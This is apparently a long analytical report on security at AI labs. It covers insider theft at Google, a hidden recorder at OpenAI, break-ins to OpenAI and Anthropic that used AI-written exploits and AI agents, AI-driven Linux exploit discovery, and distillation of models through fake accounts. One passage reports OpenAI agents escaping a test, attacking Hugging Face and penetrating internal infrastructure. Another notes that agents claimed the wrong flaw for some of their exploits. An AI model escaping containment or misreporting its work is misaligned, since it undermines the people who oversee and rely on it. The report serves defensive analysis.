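Narrower access would have reduced the loss without preventing it. Ding worked on software for GPUs and may not have needed the internal specifications of TPU chips or the designs of network cards, but he could hardly have done his job without documents on GPU systems. Compartmentation had the same limit with Fuchs at Los Alamos. Vetting at the time of hiring would probably not have helped either, because Ding had been at Google for three years before he began taking files.

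Google tracked certain data transfers and logged the files employees sent to outside storage, so it had a record of Ding's uploads, but it did not stop them. Copying the material into Apple Notes and then into new PDFs helped Ding evade the tracking, probably because the new files no longer carried the names and labels of the originals. He also took the files gradually. The government's total of 1,255 documents averages fewer than four a day, a rate that an alarm set for sudden bulk transfers could easily miss.

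A ban on uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have blocked the route Ding used, though it would have inconvenienced employees somewhat. He could still have photographed his screen. At ten seconds a page, the two thousand or so pages of trade secrets would have taken him less than six hours, but colleagues might have noticed him doing it.

Google's rules on outside employment depended on employees' honesty. Ding's contract barred him from related work elsewhere, but he did such work without reporting it. In April 2023, eight months before Google learned of Zhisuan, Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. Someone checking Chinese start-up events for the names of staff with sensitive access might have found him sooner. But such checks intrude on employees' private lives, and would be unfair if a company applied them only to its Chinese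 staff.

Comparing Ding's badge scans with flight records or camera footage would have exposed the deception. Google's system raised an alert if an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, but it needed a login to compare with the badge scan. Prosecutors do not say whether it raised an alert in December 2023. Google also automatically limited network access from China, yet Ding uploaded files from there on 2 December.

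The most damaging failure was probably the follow-up on 8 December. Google already knew that Ding had sent files to a personal account, and its logs had recorded the earlier uploads, but it did not find them until three weeks later. In the meantime, he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer. A rule requiring a search of an employee's full transfer history after any confirmed upload would have taken little effort. The search would have come too late to prevent the original copying, but Google might have secured the files before he downloaded them.

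### When the new employer is another American company

Companies also go to court over employees who leave for a competitor, with no foreign government involved. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued one of its former engineers, who left for OpenAI, on similar grounds. These are allegations, and a company that loses staff has an interest in discouraging others from leaving.

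In a civil case, the former employer generally has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. It can ask for damages or an order that stops the use of its secrets. Its argument is strongest when the employee copied files before leaving, because documents can save a competitor much trial and error. The employee can reply that the material was not secret, that he never used it, or that he brought only his skill with him. In California, where many AI companies have their offices, employers generally cannot ban staff from joining a competitor.

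Even in Ding's case, it is hard to separate stolen material from what an engineer learned on the job. Zhisuan advertised experience with Google's platform, which a former Google engineer could have claimed without stealing any files. Prosecutors had the copied documents to show a jury. A lab can search a departing employee's file transfers before the last day of work, but it has no comparable way to establish which design details he remembers.

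## The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors have charged him with illegal recording, not with theft or espionage, and he has pleaded not guilty. The secrets at risk were mostly spoken, unlike in the case of Linwei Ding, who copied documents from Google.

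### What OpenAI found

Someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Staff found the device during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times.

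The room had no camera at the time. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports from the complaint that cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which filmed him entering on 5 October and looking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

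OpenAI fired him and said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the files, but it doesn't cover what executives said in the room. A recording of a research meeting could reveal algorithmic insights without any access to the code repository.

### What prosecutors allege

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used one of OpenAI's AI tools to find out where and when executives met. He asked about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars, and where company leaders met outside partners. He also looked up which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to The Indian Express. Antena 3 reports that he asked repeatedly about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.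 Officials from the ministry visited OpenAI on 9 September, and he later searched for details of the meeting, including Slack messages about it.

Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked how to build, hide and remotely access a continuous recorder. Investigators said the account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own, according to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that he wrote the prompts.

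The evidence about Saudi Arabia comes mainly from the detention memorandum, in which prosecutors argued for keeping Alfozan in jail until trial. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. When the royal wrote in May that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He said he would stay at OpenAI until the shares it had promised him vested.

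Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", with items such as finding an apartment and getting Alfozan's son a Saudi passport. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when he was due to go on parental leave. His wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for, according to prosecutors.

All this would fit either a man stealing secrets for a government or an engineer planning to take a good job at home. None of the messages quoted in the press contains a request for information about OpenAI. In October, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

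On 23 November, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and kept AI-generated transcripts of some, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He also appeared to have uploaded at least some of the files to Dropbox. On his phone, investigators found a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

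A device installed on 28 September can't account for all of this, because even running without a break until the end of 30 September, it would have captured at most 72 hours. If the prosecutors' description is right, Alfozan must have recorded earlier in the month, either with another device or by planting this one more than once. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, but had probably already missed weeks of earlier recording.

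### The defence's reply and the state of the case

Alfozan's lawyer told reporters in October that the allegations were out of character, and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a federal recording statute, Mint reports. That statute makes it a crime to intercept a private conversation with a device, or to try to. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone discussed a trade secret or that a foreign government wanted the recording. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, but prosecutors say Alfozan did not attend many of the meetings he recorded.

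The maximum sentence is five years. Acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government carries up to ten, but the Department of Justice has not charged Alfozan with that. It did bring that charge against two former Twitter employees whom it accused of working for Saudi Arabia.

His lawyers have described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Curiosity could explain why someone would build a recorder, but it less easily explains dozens of labelled recordings of other people's meetings, if a jury accepts that he made them. The lawyers also say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had held a green card (permanent residence) since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. His US citizenship interview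 was due on 6 November, which his lawyers cited as evidence that he did not mean to flee.

Magistrate judge Alex Tse nevertheless refused to release Alfozan on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail and deny him travel documents, but Tse thought he might have access to much larger sums. In mid-November, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government on Alfozan's part, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices. Tse replied that there was "no spy story" before the court and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond.

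Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. He may not contact OpenAI employees, according to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Further charges remain possible. Prosecutors opposing his release objected that the defence seemed to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC.

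### Protecting meetings

Whoever planted the recorder, the case shows how little equipment it takes to listen in on a lab's executives. People who search rooms for such devices usually combine a physical inspection with instruments that detect radio signals or hidden electronics. A recorder that only stores sound sends no radio signal, so a radio detector would miss it, but someone looking behind the television would find it.

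How much a device records depends on how often staff search the room. With weekly searches, a recorder planted at a random time would run for three and a half days on average, even if the searchers never missed one. Daily searches would cut that to half a day. A lab could search a few rooms daily, but could hardly do so for every room where engineers discuss their work. OpenAI said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to put devices in other parts of the building, and his phone reportedly held photographs of television panels elsewhere in the offices.

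Restricting who can enter is probably more useful. Alfozan had no authority to be in the executive conference room, yet he walked in on 5 October. A badge lock with a short list of names would have kept him out or forced him to borrow someone's badge. Cleaners and technicians still need to get in, so the lab would have to vet or accompany them. It could also ask people to leave their phones outside its most sensitive room, and either remove the television or block the ports. These measures don't protect against an invited participant who remembers what he heard.

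Corridor cameras had repeatedly filmed Alfozan near the room before anyone found the device. Such footage is of little use until someone has a reason to look at it, and an engineer walking past a conference room in an open office is not suspicious.

Calendars show which rooms are worth bugging, and when. Many companies let all staff see them to make meetings easier to arrange, and few people would consider a room booking secret. Someone reviewing the company's operational security would consider how a spy could use that information. The company could hide the title, room and guest list of sensitive meetings from everyone who isn't invited.

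AI search tools make this more urgent, because they can gather scattered details from calendars, documents and messages into one answer. A lab can restrict such a tool to material the user is already allowed to open, but that helps only if those permissions are narrow, and employees had warned OpenAI for years that too much information was open to too many staff. A lab can also log questions and look for unusual combinations. For example, someone who asks how many people a room holds is probably booking a meeting, but if the same person also asks where the executives meet and what was said to a foreign ministry, a security officer should probably talk to them.

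That conversation should start with a question rather than an accusation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and regularly attended events connecting Silicon Valley with the kingdom. In September he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended, according to Antena 3. He therefore had a plausible innocent reason to be curious about the ministry's visit, though hardly a reason to enter the executives' conference room.

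### Friendly questions, job offers and travel

Spies can also use elicitation, which means drawing out information in what seems to be ordinary conversation, to get employees to reveal secrets without realizing it. Suppose a stranger at a party remarks that a lab's next model must have needed twice as many chips as the last one. An engineer who knows better may correct him without thinking. The stranger then asks something else that sounds harmless. After several such conversations with different employees, he may have a good picture of the training run.

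OpenAI trains its staff to recognise spying. Mint describes a scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work while their children play. Company leaders have also warned that outsiders may offer employees money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. As an example of seduction, trainers tell the story of an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign intelligence operation sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

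OpenAI also tells employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport so that other passengers can't read along, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case a spy has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff. These habits take almost no effort. Training against elicitation is harder to assess, because a successful spy gets information without the employee noticing. A lab could test it by hiring people to approach staff with friendly questions, much as companies send their own employees fake phishing emails.

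This kind of training mainly protects honest employees from outsiders. If the allegations are true, it would not have stopped Alfozan, although it might have made a colleague more likely to notice him.

A lab could close some of that gap by asking everyone with sensitive access to report job offers from foreign governments and state-backed companies, as well as strangers who keep asking about their work. Americans with security clearances already have to report many of their foreign contacts and trips. Job offers like these are legal, and Alfozan was free to consider one. But if OpenAI had known that a Saudi royal was recruiting him, it could have kept him away from documents about its Saudi negotiations.

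Someone who has decided to spy won't report his contacts, so the reporting rule is useful mostly because other employees will. Several reports about the same stranger can reveal an operation that no single employee could see. Employees will report less if they expect to lose a project or a promotion over it, so the security team has to treat an approach as something that happened to the employee and not hold it against him, especially when he comes from the country behind the approach.

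Labs also need rules for travel. Border officials in many countries can inspect or copy a laptop, so labs can lend travellers one that holds no sensitive files. Travellers can also tell the security team where they are going, so that the team can more easily notice if someone uses their account from another country. But an employer can't forbid an employee to leave the country, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. Ali Alzabarah, one of the two former Twitter employees, left before prosecutors could charge him, while the FBI arrested Alfozan three days before his flight.

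### Vetting and foreign nationals

The case has added to an older dispute over whether labs should employ people from countries that spy on them. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Even a loyal employee can be a risk if his parents live under a government willing to threaten them. A foreign state may also find it easier to recruit people who speak its language, follow its news and might want to move back.

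But the labs depend heavily on foreign staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint. A lab that excluded Chinese researchers would lose some of its best people, and some of them would join Chinese competitors, legally and permanently taking their knowledge with them. For a lab worried about losing algorithmic insights, excluding these researchers could do more damage than the espionage it prevented.

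American law also limits what a lab may do. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to reject or dismiss people because of their national origin, so OpenAI could not lawfully have turned Alfozan down for being Saudi. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from rejection over their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions where the government imposes a security or citizenship requirement, but a company can't create an exception by declaring its own work sensitive. Export rules can require a licence before a company shows certain technology to a foreign employee, though they treat permanent residents much like citizens.

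It is harder to say whether nationality predicts betrayal. The best-known cases involve both Americans and foreigners. Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were Americans. Ding is a Chinese national. Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee convicted by a jury in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen. Prosecutors said he had passed on private data about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A handful of famous cases can't settle the question, and even a full count of convictions would leave out the spies nobody caught and partly reflect where investigators had looked.

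Nationality is a poor filter, even though nationals of some countries are plausibly at higher risk because their governments recruit more aggressively and have more ways to pressure them. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them from such countries, and that one in 500 of those 1,000 will steal secrets, against one in 2,000 of the others. The lab then has two thieves in each group. If it dismissed all 1,000, it would lose 998 honest employees and still have half its thieves. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any risk that is low in both groups.

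A citizens-only rule would have kept Alfozan out when he joined OpenAI in July 2025, but it might not have two years later, because he was already applying for citizenship. Background checks at hiring also have a more general weakness. Aviv Nahum, the chief executive of a start-up that sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that employers establish who someone is and then assume that what he does afterwards is legitimate. Nahum has a product to sell, but Ding's case supports his point.

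Labs can repeat the checks for employees with sensitive access, such as those who handle weights or attend executive meetings, and ask all of them the same questions about outside work, debts and contacts with foreign governments. Many employees would resent this, and some would leave for a company that didn't ask. But asking everyone in these jobs is easier to defend in court than a rule for Saudi or Chinese staff alone, and a rule for Saudi staff would have missed Abouammo.

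## Break-ins to OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems

Vetting employees does not protect against outsiders who take over an employee's account. Outsiders got into OpenAI's internal systems in 2023 and again in July 2026, and into Anthropic's by early October 2026. Security researchers carried out both 2026 break-ins and reported their findings. There is no sign that any intruder reached model weights, but code and internal conversations were much easier to reach.

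### Three ways in

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A Reuters story in The Indian Express adds that the details concerned the GPT-4 model. The public does not know how the hacker got in or who noticed. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means one employee's login was enough to read them.

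In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's code through its public discussion forum, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal article. On 23 July they found a flaw in how Discourse, the outside software that runs the forum, handled certain image files. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in a version for vetted security specialists, to write code that would exploit the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had produced working code.

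On the forum's server, the researchers found tokens, the digital keys that keep users logged in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through ChatGPT, the researchers could read files in the company's shared code repository. As proof, they proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* dates the breach to 25 July and Hacktron's public announcement to 18 September. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid the researchers $6,500.

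Hacktron says it compromised several employees' accounts and stopped once it realised it could open sensitive data. OpenAI says its review found only "limited reads" of code changes and of the repository's metadata (information about the files, not their contents). Both accounts can be true if OpenAI is describing what the researchers opened and Hacktron is describing what they could have opened. Hacktron's account matters more for judging the defences, because a thief would have used all the access available.

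Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, got into Anthropic's internal systems through business software that thousands of other companies use. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral told Anthropic in early October, under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The Washington Post made the break-in public on 26 October.

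Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the agents reached. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says the agents did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm the kinds of data Cathedral listed.

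They also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, according to Inc. Russia.

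Each company has something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only hours before the story appeared. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings for the Post. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better. His view supports Cathedral on how bad the weakness was, but not necessarily on which files its agents read.

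The break-ins are little evidence of how well the model weights would withstand an attacker who wanted them. Hacktron stopped on purpose, Cathedral says it limited itself, and nobody has reported an attempt on the weights in either case. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that labs guard their models like a vault and that the recent incidents did not get through.

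### Code and chat that most employees can read

Some OpenAI employees had warned about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff took their concerns to top executives and the board. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some concluded from these conversations that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed the recording device in its conference room.

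In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, so that OpenAI's discoveries would benefit Chinese developers too. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after the hacker took the details about GPT-4.

Much of the criticism concerns how much a single account can access. Besides the shared code repository, employees worried about Slack and GitHub, a code-sharing service where OpenAI used to store much of its research documentation. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive code elsewhere. A spokesperson called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

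This reply is more reassuring about weights than about algorithmic insights. OpenAI says the shared repository contains no critical details of its models, but people familiar with the company's architecture told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds many algorithmic secrets. A rival might learn a great deal from hundreds of small improvements, even if none would look critical to someone reviewing the files one at a time.

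A former OpenAI engineer, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the company "started like Los Alamos", with scientists and tinkerers working at the cutting edge. Like Los Alamos, OpenAI has free discussion, but it is less isolated because employees share code and messages through services they can reach over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic keep a fairly open culture because it attracts researchers and helps them have ideas.

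A lab could compartmentalize access by account while still letting engineers explain their work to colleagues on other projects. An engineer's chatbot, for instance, could open only the projects he works on and need new approval to open anything else. The approvals would mostly burden engineers who fix problems across many projects.

### Outside software and unreviewed tools

A lab that protects its own code well can still be vulnerable through its suppliers. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first attacked the company's own software and turned to outside products only when that failed. A forum or sales program that holds no research may still be connected to systems that do. Stamos called such connections an enormous problem for any company.

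The Hacktron breach depended on a mistake by OpenAI as well as the flaw in Discourse. Without that mistake, the researchers would still have controlled the forum, but the tokens they found there would not have given them access to ChatGPT. OpenAI has since narrowed what the forum's tokens can do and cancelled the affected ones. A lab can't prevent flaws in a supplier's product, but it can limit what an intruder gains from them by giving each product only the data it needs and making sure that a login for one service doesn't open another. Anthropic also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

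Anthropic leaked internal information twice in March 2026 through its own mistakes. It first misconfigured a system for managing its web content, which made information about the unreleased Claude Mythos public earlier than planned. Later that month, it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai treats these lapses as evidence of a low baseline of security.

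OpenAI employees also worried about the company's internal tools. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of tools such as sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes. Someone who opens a network connection to run an experiment could leave a way in for outsiders. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

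None of the three intruders is known to have used a modified tool, so the evidence for this weakness comes from elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's research infrastructure. Given his position, he had no reason to exaggerate this. Unlike an outside attacker, the agents started from inside, but a test environment that fails to contain them probably has gaps that an outsider could use too.

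### What it costs to find a way in

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI and took under 72 hours, according to Infobae. The model wrote the code that exploited the image flaw, and the researchers carried out the rest of the attack by hand. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of Abundant Security, said that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such flaws. AI makes that skill available to many more people. Anthropic gives only qualified specialists access to the version that Hacktron used, but the security firm ThreatDown reports that illicit access to such accounts sells on online forums for as little as $800.

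Cathedral's results are harder to interpret. Its AI agents succeeded within hours after its people had failed for days, but it apparently changed its target at the same time, from Anthropic's own software to software from Anthropic's suppliers, which may have been easier to break into. Security researchers quoted by TRT Haber blamed poor basic security practices with third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

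OpenAI has published much better figures on cost. In mid-October 2026 it used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the world's cloud infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the process:

1. AI agents picked out the roughly 7% of the code that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach.
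2. Other agents searched it and came back with 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A further group tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and managed it for 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. Agents then wrote exploits, the programs that use a flaw to attack. They produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.
5. The system drafted patches, and human researchers reviewed the results before reporting them to the people who maintain Linux.

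The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. The cost is falling quickly. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that a run in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company sells both the models and a defence against them. The figures also leave out the salaries of the people who checked the results. The checking was needed because, in an early run, 20 of 200 exploits used a different flaw from the one the agents claimed. But there is some outside confirmation. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, after ten days, the maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43, and people were publicly discussing another 299.

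### Less time to install a patch

In total, 403 of the flaws, more than four in ten, were already publicly known or being fixed. If different people find the same flaws this often, attackers are probably finding some of them too. A company can no longer assume that a hard-to-find flaw will stay unknown.

The time between discovering a flaw and confirming an exploit for it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to attacksurfaceai. A company that installs updates once a month leaves a new patch waiting for 15 days on average. That was tolerable when attackers needed months, but now they could have a working exploit for nearly all of those 15 days. Attackers can also learn from the patch itself, since anyone can compare the old and new code in open software such as Linux and see what was wrong.

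Installing every patch immediately is difficult. Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 flaws per release, after several years at roughly 500, according to TechSpot (2026). Any update can break something that worked, and a kernel update usually requires a restart, which would interrupt a training run. Labs can patch internet-connected machines first and use isolation to limit what an intruder gains on the others.

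OpenAI warns that, for now, a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary user account on a system without the latest patches effectively has full control of that system. If so, a stolen login or a low-ranking insider is more dangerous than before. A lab that relies on Linux permissions to keep most employees out of sensitive files would have to assume that any of them, or anyone using their accounts, could bypass those permissions on an outdated machine.

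The experiment does not show that someone could steal a lab's weights for $1,279. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains that the attacker must already have an account on the machine, because these flaws alone do not let anyone in from the internet. OpenAI tested an ordinary desktop system with its usual protections on, but presumably with nobody watching for intruders. A thief would still need to get into the lab's systems, find the machines that hold the weights, break through whatever isolates them and move terabytes of data out without setting off an alarm.

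Hardening the system reduced the number of exploits far more than it raised the cost of each one. On a hardened Linux kernel that exposes less code to attack, the same process produced 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The comparison is rough because the searches differed in scale. Still, it makes sense for a lab to remove software it doesn't need, because that leaves attackers less code to exploit.

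### OpenAI's security sprints

In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers from their projects to defence. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide sprint of more than 250 people across over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. That was a quick response, but it also suggests that many serious flaws had gone unnoticed until someone looked for them.

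AI agents did much of the searching and wrote all the patches. Sorting the findings took a lot of work, since 37% were duplicates and the agents could reproduce only 19.5% on a running system. Some of the rest were false alarms, while for others the test did not run properly. After the reproduction check, the company puts the false positive rate at 0.81%. Engineers also found that some patches they had accepted into the code had not yet reached every machine that needed them.

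OpenAI's strategy relies on its engineers using its newest models before the public can and giving them full access to the company's code. Attackers work from outside, often with freely downloadable models, which Brockman estimates are only a few months behind in cyber ability. Early access did not help OpenAI against Hacktron, whose researchers used a competitor's newest model within about a day of its release.

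OpenAI announced another sprint on 2 November, after Reuters asked about the employees' warnings. Cathedral's researchers will take part, using OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's own teams. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) reported that the work was still being prepared and that OpenAI had published no results. Hiring Cathedral, which has just broken into a competitor's systems, is sensible because it has shown that it examines suppliers' software as well as the lab's own.

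But a sprint to find and fix flaws does not by itself reduce what employees can read. The 2023 hacker took details from channels that every employee could open, and fixing software would have stopped him only if it had kept him from getting a login. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Moving a quarter of the production engineers to defence is some evidence that they can, at least for a few weeks. Narrowing employees' access would be a harder test, because it slows research permanently.

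OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Reporting a critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. The top base reward remains at the $100,000 reported in ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025), but bonuses can now bring it to $172,000. In one of OpenAI's examples, reporting a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with a single click would earn $51,577, about eight times what Hacktron received for reaching the company's code.

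## Copying a model by questioning it: the distillation campaigns

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without a break-in by asking the model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing it to American models without permission, often through fake accounts.

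### How distillation works

Developers call the model that answers the questions the teacher, and the one that learns from them the student. The work has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills through the choice and number of prompts. Thousands of programming tasks, for instance, will mostly teach programming.
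2. Collect the answers. A program sends the prompts and stores what comes back.
3. Clean the answers. Developers check their quality and keep the best examples. With code they can run it, and with mathematics they can compare the result with a known solution.
4. Train the student on what remains. Training adjusts the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher did.

Distillation can use a small number of answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters investigation. They used another OpenAI model to translate and process the answers into 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them.

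The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the highly graded ones more likely.

The most valuable material is the teacher model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes reasoning as among the most expensive abilities to develop. A student model trained on these steps can imitate them, rather than having to work out how to solve hard problems from the final answers alone.

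### What the student gets and what it misses

Distillation works best for skills that a developer can define and check, such as writing code or using software tools. It works less well for broad ability, because the student learns little about subjects that nobody asked the teacher about. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the same Reuters investigation, states that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A 2026 White House memo, described by ASIS International, warned of distilled products that appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks". A student can do well on familiar tests and still be clearly worse than its teacher at unusual work.

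A thief who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities he never thought to ask about. He can also train away its refusals. A distiller can't retrain the teacher, so if Claude refuses to answer questions about making a weapon, those answers never reach the student. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a developer has to choose to include refusals in the training data. But the student still starts with less of the dangerous knowledge than a stolen copy would have.

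Distillation also has advantages over theft. The developer gets a model of its own design, which it can publish under its own name, and it can repeat the process whenever the teacher improves. Distillation is also cheap. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges in the largest distillation campaign known by June 2026. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $720,000, less than a hundredth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

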